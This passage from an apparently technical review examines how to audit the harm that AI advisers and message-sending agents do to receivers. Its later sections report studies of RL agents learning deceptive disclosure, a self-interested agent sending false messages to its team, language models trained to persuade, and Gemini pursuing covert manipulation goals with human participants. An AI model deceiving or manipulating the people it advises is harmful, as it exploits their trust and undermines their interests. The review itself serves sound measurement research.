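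Researchers who study people using AI advice face a similar measurement problem. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers experiments in which people answer a question, see an AI's answer and then give a final one. Its rational benchmark is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who chooses, case by case, between the person's first answer and the AI's. Its rational baseline is the higher of the payoffs from always using the person's first answer and always using the AI's.

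That baseline is more demanding than $V_0$ because it already includes everything one of the two advisers knows. People can fall short of it and still do better than they would with no advice.

Since the cases are often texts, the paper computes the benchmark twice, getting an upper bound by treating every case as unique and a lower bound by clustering the cases, with the number of clusters set by cross-validation. It then divides the gap between people's performance and the benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. To separate the two, the paper calculates how well an ideal decision-maker would do if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.

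They reanalysed three published experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Always following the AI would have done better than the participants did in every condition, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from seeing the participants' answers as well, so the experiment had little chance of showing people and AI doing better together. In the experiment by Bansal and co-authors, people answered law-school admission questions. The participants beat the baseline but captured only a small part of the available improvement. Bansal and co-authors suspected that people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that they did, but that this caused very little of their loss, and nearly all of it came from trusting the AI on the wrong questions.

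A firm can fail in the same two ways. It may hire too many of the recommended students, or it may hire the right number and pick the wrong ones.

To find out which information people leave unused, researchers ask how much an ideal decision-maker who knows the people's decisions $D$ would gain from also seeing a signal $V$:

$$\text{unused value of } V = R(D \cup V) - R(D)$$

Here $R$ is the ideal decision-maker's expected payoff. If a firm hires nobody under Half-way, its decisions contain no information and the unused value of the letters is 1/6.

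In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) applied this to a deepfake-detection experiment by Groh and co-authors. Participants watched a video and stated, in steps of 1%, how likely it was to be fake. They then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their answer. The payoff was 1 minus the squared error. Guo and colleagues used seven hand-labelled features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face. Because some features are useful only in combination, they averaged each feature's contribution over all the combinations it could join. A flickering face had the most unused value for people and the least for the AI. Showing people the AI's prediction reduced the unused value, but much of it remained.

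*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* later reanalyzed the same data, with 5,524 participants. The AI's predictions held about 65% of the value possible with all the available information, people's own judgments 15%, and their judgments after seeing the AI's prediction 30%. These percentages describe what an ideal reader could gain from the judgments, so they are closer to a potential surplus than to the participants' actual gains, which can only be lower.

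Human receivers also have their own knowledge, and they must keep it in the silent arm. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) express the realized benefit of AI advice as the value it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. One cause of the penalty is correlation neglect, or counting the same evidence twice.

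Suppose the firm checks the same references as in the earlier example, where a good one triples the odds, but only one student in five is strong. A student with a good reference then has a 43% chance of being strong, and the firm declines. A professor who has read the same references writes letters for exactly the students with good ones. If the firm treats his letter as independent evidence, it triples the odds again, estimates a 69% chance and hires. The letters add no information, and the firm loses 0.04 per student.

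Experiments with people also need a control condition with uninformative messages, because a message can change people's behaviour without informing them. In the hotel-review data, *Explanations are a Means to an End* finds that highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Without the random condition, an auditor would have attributed the whole 10-point gain to the content of the highlights.

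### Language models standing in for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so auditors may want to use language models as the receivers. Evidence from June 2026 only partly supports doing so. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned trial records from London's Old Bailey into persuasion games. A prosecutor presents the evidence in three rounds, and a language model playing the court decides after each round whether to convict. The prompt specifies how the model should update its beliefs, for example by Bayes' rule or by moving only part of the way to the correct posterior, like the underreacting firms described earlier.

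Large models followed these instructions fairly well. When told to use Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases if the most incriminating evidence came first and in 22% if the least incriminating evidence came first. When told to underreact, it convicted in 26% and 2.5%, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, hardly distinguished strong evidence from weak when told to use Bayes' rule, convicting in 47% and 31% of cases. Further training on the updating rules reduced its average error in beliefs from 0.24 to 0.18 on rule settings it hadn't trained on. The order of the evidence affected all the models' verdicts in ways Bayes' rule doesn't allow, even when the prompt asked them to use it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

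Most of these tests compare a model with an equation, but an auditor needs to know whether the model behaves like a person. The paper makes one comparison with people, using real verdicts from 446 court sessions. It estimates each judge's updating rule from the verdicts and puts the rule in the prompt. For the stronger models, this matched the verdicts about 4.7% to 9.1% better than describing the judge's persona. That improvement is relative to another kind of prompt, so an auditor can't tell from it how large the remaining error is.

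The audit's result can depend on the updating rule, because a firm that strongly underreacts gains nothing from Half-way letters. An auditor can use simulated receivers to find which kinds of people a sender might harm, but needs at least a small sample of real decisions on the same messages to claim that it does harm them.

### When the scheme changes which states occur

So far the states have come from a fixed distribution. In many environments, the receiver's action affects later states, so the sender's scheme shapes the states that the auditor records.

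Suppose the professor uses Cautious, and strong students start to choose other universities because they see that half of them go without letters. The strong share of the class falls from 1/3 to 1/5. An auditor who applies the procedure to the recorded students finds that the firm earns 1/10 and would earn 1/5 under full disclosure, so the recovered fraction is 1/2. But under Open the strong students would have stayed and the firm would have earned 1/3, so the true fraction is 0.3. The auditor's estimate is too high because it takes the recorded states as given and leaves out the harm the sender did by changing them.

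The auditor therefore can't reuse one set of recorded states for all three arms. The auditor has to run the whole environment separately for each arm, with a receiver trained in that arm, and compare the long-run payoffs. Cheng and colleagues' trials last three rounds but don't raise this problem, because no verdict changes whether the defendant was guilty.

If the state changes slowly, shuffling messages within an episode leaves information in the silent arm, because a message from the previous step still carries a good deal of information about the current state. Taking the whole sequence of messages from a different episode avoids this. The open arm should show the receiver only what the sender sees, just as a professor who knows his students' grades but not their ability can disclose only the grades.

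Reinforcement learning also fails more often than a table of best responses does, and each failure biases the result in a predictable direction. A poorly trained receiver in the open arm makes full disclosure look less valuable than it is, and so makes the sender look more generous. The auditor can catch some of these failures from the results already collected. A receiver that sees everything the sender sees could produce the sender's messages itself, so it should earn at least as much as one given the real messages. If it earns less, the auditor should train it again.

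## What have experiments with trained senders reported?

Researchers in this field usually judge a sender by its own reward. Readers often have to infer how well the receiver did from other numbers in the paper, and sometimes they can't.

### One game, five ways of training

Lin and colleagues trained a professor and a firm together on the recommendation letter problem, with the professor sending a message of 0 or 1. The firm always learned by A2C, a standard method in which one network chooses actions and a second estimates how good they are. The professor learned by one of five methods. Each result averages at least 15 random seeds, including the ones that failed.

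The simplest method, a policy gradient, treats the message as an action and makes it more likely when the professor does well afterwards. A second method, the signaling gradient, adds a term for the message's effect on the firm:

$$\nabla_\eta V \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,W(s,a)\,\bigl(\nabla_\eta \log \varphi_\eta(m \mid s) + \nabla_\eta \log \rho(a \mid m)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the weights of the professor's network, $V$ for his expected reward, and $W(s,a)$ for his expected reward when the firm takes action $a$ in state $s$. The last term shifts the message to make the firm more likely to take actions that reward the professor. Computing this term requires access to the firm's network during training, but the trained professor doesn't need that access.

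DIAL, an older method for teams with a common goal, passes the firm's learning signal back into the professor's network and does not use the professor's own reward. The last two methods are the two gradients, each with a penalty for violating obedience.

| How the professor learned | Where training ended | Payoffs calculated for that outcome (sender, receiver) |
|---|---|---|
| Either gradient without the penalty | Silence | (0, 0) |
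| DIAL | Open | (1/3, 1/3) |
| Either gradient with the penalty | Close to Sender-optimal | (just under 2/3, just above 0) |

The game was the same in every row, so an auditor who knew only the payoffs could not have predicted the scheme. In the DIAL experiment, the professor was trained on the firm's reward, so the result doesn't show a self-interested professor choosing honesty.

### The extended obedience constraint

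Ordinary obedience treats each message as a recommended action, which the receiver either follows or ignores. Lin and colleagues found this too rigid for a receiver that learns by trial and error, since a few bad recommendations can lead it to ignore the sender altogether. Their version allows any set of messages and uses the receiver's current responses. For every pair of messages $m$ and $m'$ it requires

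$$C(m,m') = \sum_s d(s)\,\varphi(m \mid s)\sum_a \bigl[\rho(a \mid m) - \rho(a \mid m')\bigr]\,v(s,a) \;\ge\; 0$$

where $d(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs. In tasks with several steps, the receiver's expected long-run reward takes the place of $v(s,a)$. The inequality means that after message $m$, the receiver does at least as well with its usual response to $m$ as it would with its usual response to $m'$.

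In the letter example, suppose the firm hires with probability $h_1$ after a 1 and $h_0$ after a 0. With $x$ and $y$ as the chances that a strong and a weak student get a 1, the two constraints are

$$C(1,0) = (h_1 - h_0)\,\frac{x - 2y}{3}, \qquad C(0,1) = (h_1 - h_0)\,\frac{1 + x - 2y}{3}$$

If a firm hires exactly the students with a 1, then $h_1 - h_0 = 1$ and the constraints reduce to the two ordinary obedience inequalities. If the firm reads the messages the other way round, $h_1 - h_0$ is negative and the constraints favour the scheme with the labels swapped, so there is no need to fix the labels in advance. But if the firm ignores the messages, both expressions are zero under every scheme, so a training log in which the constraint always holds is not evidence that the messages have any value.

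Training penalizes the professor whenever some $C(m,m')$ is negative. Lin and colleagues set the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, by hand, which worked better than a method that adjusts it automatically. They also tried a stricter rule that requires the sum of $C$ over all message pairs to be at least a margin $\epsilon$. The honesty score $|x-y|$ rose with both $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, and levelled off once $\lambda$ passed about 3.75 or $\epsilon$ passed about 0.15.

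That score is the recovered fraction for a firm whose threshold equals the prior, so it overstates what this firm gets. The margin doesn't guarantee the firm a surplus either, because the total includes the slack in the "don't hire" inequality, which is 1/3 under Sender-optimal even though the firm gains nothing there.

### What the published curves allow

Lin and colleagues mainly measure success by the sender's reward. They also plot the sum of both rewards to show that a self-interested and somewhat deceptive sender need not harm social welfare. In the letter example, the sum is 2/3 under both Open and Sender-optimal, so it is a poor test of this claim.

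A reader can still find the firm's reward by subtracting the sender's curve from the sum. This reward equals the firm's realized surplus because the no-information benchmark is 0, and dividing it by 1/3 gives the realized fraction. For the signaling gradient with the penalty, the paper also plots how often each type of student gets each message and how often the firm hires after each message. An auditor could use those probabilities to calculate every measure discussed so far for two-message schemes, although the paper reports only the honesty score.

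The second task, Reaching Goals, allows much less. A receiver moves around a 3×3 or 5×5 grid for 50 steps. The receiver wants green apples, the sender wants it to reach red ones, and each loses reward for every step the receiver spends far from the apple that player prefers. The sender sees the whole map, while the receiver sees only its own position. The signaling gradient made a clear difference in this task, unlike in the letter task, where one student's outcome doesn't affect the next.

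An auditor measuring a surplus in this task would need one receiver trained without messages and another trained with the position of the green apple in view. Lin and colleagues trained receivers that could see their preferred apple, but used them to show that the sender earns less when the receiver knows more. Those receivers' reward would be a reasonable estimate of the full-disclosure benchmark, but the auditor would still lack the no-information benchmark.

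### A liar in a team that can't adapt

In the letter experiments, both sides learned together. Blumenkamp and Prorok had earlier studied receivers that stop learning before the self-interested sender arrives, in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They first trained a cooperative team whose members exchange messages through a neural network. They then replaced one member with an agent that maximizes only its own reward, and trained it while the others' policies stayed fixed. In a final stage, the team could learn again.

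Two of the tasks reward agents for being the first to enter a square. In the third, 16 agents travel to separate goals along paths where they can block one another. The table gives the average reward per agent over 100 episodes.

| Task | Team: newcomer muted | Team: newcomer sending | Team: after relearning | Newcomer: muted | Newcomer: sending | Newcomer: after team relearns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
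| Coverage | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Coverage of one half | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

This is direct evidence that receivers can do worse with messages than without them. Each team member loses about 13 in the two coverage tasks and 19 in path planning. The newcomer had no instruction to deceive. When Blumenkamp and Prorok removed the competition for squares by giving the newcomer a separate area, its messages made no difference to performance.

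Summing the rewards would have hidden the damage in two of the three tasks. With five team members and one newcomer, the rewards in the half-coverage task add up to about 265 whether or not the newcomer can send, because the number of squares to claim is limited. In full coverage, the total falls by 2% while the team loses 22%. The total drops sharply only in path planning, where misled agents get in each other's way and it falls from about 438 to 171.

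The muted condition is an imperfect silent arm because nobody retrained the team to work with a member that sends nothing. If the team earned less in that condition for this reason, the true losses are larger than those in the table.

Relearning undid most of the harm, and the newcomer ended up worse off than when it was muted. In the coverage tasks, the team earned slightly more than it had with a muted newcomer. That gain doesn't prove the messages had become useful, because the relearning team had extra training against this opponent and the team in the muted comparison did not.

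Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a decoder on the honest members' messages to reconstruct what each sender had observed. For coverage, its mean average precision (where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 on the honest members' messages and 0.29 on the newcomer's. They conclude that the newcomer sends false information, which is right for a team that still uses the old code. But the low score doesn't show that the newcomer's messages were uninformative, because a decoder trained on them might have recovered more.

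An auditor can get the sender's gain and a rough estimate of the realized surplus from these results, but not the recovered fraction, because no version of the experiment gives the team everything the newcomer sees.

### A receiver that knows how often the sender is truthful

Sreenivas and Larson restored the announcement that Lin and colleagues had dropped. At the start of each episode of 50 students, the professor picks $x$ and $y$ from a list, and the firm sees the choice. Both learn by trial and error over 200,000 students, and the results are averages over 100 trials.

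The professor settled on two schemes. One recommends every strong student and 45% of the weak ones. The other reverses the signals, so that a student without a letter is the better prospect. Both are close to Sender-optimal, and the professor reached them without any penalty for violating obedience. Lin and colleagues' plain gradient method, which had no announcement, ended without communication. The algorithms also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the announcement accounts for much of the difference in outcome.

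The professor averaged 0.54 per student and the firm 0.06. That gives the firm a realized fraction of 0.18 and the professor 90% of the joint gain. Both figures flatter the scheme the professor ended up with. Under that scheme a firm that responds perfectly earns only 0.033, or a tenth of what full disclosure would give. The averages probably include gains from the more generous schemes he tried along the way, so an auditor should measure the final scheme separately. (A further run with a finer list of options reports that professors who recommend every strong student recommend 52% to 62% of the weak ones. The firm would lose by following such letters, so the paper has probably swapped this range with the one for the mirror-image scheme, 38% to 48%.)

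When the professor could also charge the firm a share of its reward, the professor earned 0.55 and the firm earned 0.02.

Their second environment comes closer than the other experiments here to measuring the receiver against both benchmarks. A receiver moves around a 10×10 grid that contains apples and diamonds and wants only apples. The sender's preferences depend on an angle $\theta$. At 0° it also wants only apples, at 90° it wants only diamonds, and at 180° it loses reward whenever the receiver picks up an apple. Before each episode, the sender chooses a probability $p$. At every step it recommends the receiver's best move with probability $p$ and its own preferred move otherwise. The receiver learns when to follow the advice.

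Sreenivas and Larson also report that the receiver alone earns −20.81 if it sees about a tenth of the grid and 11.69 if it sees about half. They don't report a full-disclosure benchmark, but the aligned sender at 0° always recommends the receiver's best move, and with its help the receiver earns about 53.7 at either level of visibility. Using that payoff as the ceiling, we can calculate a realized fraction for every other sender.

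How the receiver acts when it ignores the advice matters a great deal. In the main experiment, it heads for the nearest visible apple, or moves at random if it sees none. In a second version, it searches the grid systematically, which raises its solo earnings to −11.09 and 22.33.

| Angle between the agents' interests | Low visibility, random fallback | Low visibility, systematic fallback | High visibility, random fallback | High visibility, systematic fallback |
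|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 45° | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 60° | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 180° | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

The bottom row shows how a weak baseline can mislead. A sender whose interests directly oppose the receiver's appears to give the receiver up to half of the possible gain, but almost all of this gain disappears when the receiver has a sensible way of acting alone. The random fallback was so poor that even hostile advice led the receiver to move around the grid and find apples.

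The opposed sender would also have done better to send nothing, but the model doesn't allow that. The published rewards and apple counts imply that each agent loses about 21 in reward per episode regardless of what the receiver collects. At low visibility, a receiver without advice would find almost no apples, so this sender would get about −21 instead of the −35 it gets when it gives advice.

Sreenivas and Larson conclude that senders give better advice to receivers that see more. With the random fallback, the fractions are practically equal at 30° but support this conclusion from 45° upwards. At 60°, for example, the fraction is 0.43 for the receiver that sees less and 0.75 for the one that sees more. The gain in reward at that angle is almost the same for both, at 31.8 and 31.6. The receiver that sees less had far more to learn, so the same gain is a smaller fraction of what it could have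 had.

The ceiling is only approximate. With the systematic fallback and an aligned sender, the receiver earned about 49 but could have earned 53.7 by following every recommendation, so some of these receivers were evidently undertrained.

Contracts that let the sender charge for advice can greatly reduce the receiver's reward even when the two agents want exactly the same thing (0°). At low visibility, the receiver's reward falls from 53.7 to 6.3 under such contracts, while the sender's rises from 53.7 to 78.5. The receiver still collects 64 apples, compared with 75 before, so most of its loss comes from the price of the advice, and an auditor who examined only the messages would find nothing wrong. The receiver still earns 27 more than it would alone at low visibility. At high visibility with a directly opposed sender, it earns 11.26, slightly less than the 11.69 it would earn alone.

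None of the 2026 studies discussed here directly reports a receiver's surplus against both benchmarks. Vurankaya and Topcu, for instance, compare their sender with one that already knows the receiver's private source of information, so their results measure only what the sender loses by having to learn it.

### Language models trained to persuade

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, studied arguments about controversial claims. One language model, the sender, argues for a claim. Another, the receiver, states its position on a seven-point scale, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", before and after the arguments. The sender's gain is the change in the receiver's position. Without special training, DeepSeek-R1 moved the receiver Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds, across 475 cases. GPT-4o's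 averages were 0.06 and 0.62.

Cheng and You then trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning against the same Llama receiver and also tested it on two other receivers. The table shows the results for PPO, one of the two training algorithms they used.

| Receiver | One message, untrained sender | One message, trained sender | Three rounds, untrained sender | Three rounds, trained sender |
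|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Training helped against all three receivers, so the sender hadn't merely learned the quirks of one of them. But the choice of receiver mattered far more than the training. The untrained sender moved Mistral by more than a point with a single message and didn't move Llama at all. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the levels are weak evidence about current systems.

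Some of the gains are too large for a rational receiver whose loss grows with the square of the distance between its position and the correct one. Such a receiver picks the whole number nearest to its average belief. If its initial beliefs are right on average, arguments can't raise that average, so the sender can gain only from rounding. Rounding can add at most half a point before the arguments and half a point after them, or one point in total. Mistral's average shift exceeds that limit even with the untrained sender. Other loss functions would allow larger shifts, but the simplest explanation is that Mistral is easily swayed.

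A receiver can be swayed without being harmed. The paper's theory gives the receiver a loss that depends on how well its position fits the true state, but the paper doesn't report that loss in its results, and the controversial claims being debated have no agreed correct position. An auditor can therefore compute the sender's gain but none of the receiver measures. In a human study, 45 participants judged whether the model receiver's reactions looked reasonable, but their judgments don't show whether the receiver ended up closer to the truth.

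Cheng and You also define a measure of disclosure, the conditional mutual information between each message and the state given the conversation so far, which would be the earlier mutual information score taken one message at a time. They don't report its value. Instead, they measure how similar the sender's messages are in meaning, and find that the larger models' messages become less alike as the conversation goes on. This is a weak substitute, because "the drug is safe" and "the drug is unsafe" are very similar sentences that can reveal the state completely. Ten varied arguments for the same claim may also reveal nothing, if the sender would have made them whatever the state was.

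### Agents that bargain with private knowledge

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran controlled simulations of 15 risks in groups of language-model agents. Two of the risks involve private information. In one, an agent in a cooperative chain omits, distorts or invents details to raise its own payoff, and later agents act on the false report. In the other, which they call "information asymmetry exploitation", a negotiator uses its knowledge of its counterpart's constraints to anchor its offers and take as much of the surplus as it can.

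The first is a sender problem like the others in this report, except that its agents follow prompts and incentives instead of being trained on the task. Huang and colleagues score each simulation from outside, using a risk indicator fixed in advance, and repeat every condition several times. In the simulations where agents pursue their own incentives, they find that telling agents to behave fairly often did not stop exploitation when they still gained from it.

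Bargaining differs from persuasion because the informed party makes offers as well as sending messages. Any index of exploitation then depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a seller's cost is 60 and a buyer would pay up to 100. A seller who knows this limit charges 99. Compared with no deal, the buyer gains 1 and the seller gets 39 of the total gain of 40. If they would have settled on 80 had the seller not known the limit, the buyer has lost 19 because the seller knew it. The first comparison corresponds to the sender's share and the second to a realized loss, so an auditor needs to know which an index uses before comparing it with anything else.

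### Manipulation studies with people

The largest of the recent experiments used human receivers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, rated their belief again, and decided whether to commit themselves in principle and with money.

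The model had a covert goal in both of its conditions. In one, it had instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, it pursued the goal without such instructions and had orders not to deceive. A control group read information cards instead of talking to the model.

Akbulut and colleagues measured how often the model used manipulative cues, such as exploiting a bias in someone's reasoning, and how much participants changed their beliefs or behaviour compared with the control group. The model manipulated when prompted, and it could change both beliefs and behaviour. The results varied by subject and by country, so success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another. The frequency of manipulative cues also didn't consistently predict how much participants changed.

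That last finding is one reason counting cues doesn't measure the receiver's loss, since a participant may notice the manipulation and ignore it. Akbulut and colleagues still treat manipulation as a harm in itself, because it bypasses a person's ability to reason. Their objection is to how the sender treats people, which none of the payoff measures covers, and it applies even if the manipulated person ends up better off.

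A change of belief doesn't show a loss either. Suppose a letter raises a trusting firm's estimate that a student is strong from 1/3 to 2/3, and the firm hires. The firm gains 1/6 per student if the professor uses Half-way, but loses 1/3 if he recommends everybody. Each letter changes the firm's belief and decision in the same way in both cases, so the study's two outcome measures would record the same effect per letter. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this problem, saying that a change harms someone only if it goes against that person's interests.

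The control group can't serve as the missing benchmark, because its cards were also one-sided. Comparing against it measures what the conversation adds to biased reading material, so the difference would be zero if both groups were misled equally.

There is also an ethical reason for the gap. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't justifiably cause participants real harm, so they use mild changes to indicate more serious ones. An experiment could still measure small losses safely by giving each choice a known payout of a few dollars, then comparing people who talk to the model with one group that gets no information and another that gets all of it.
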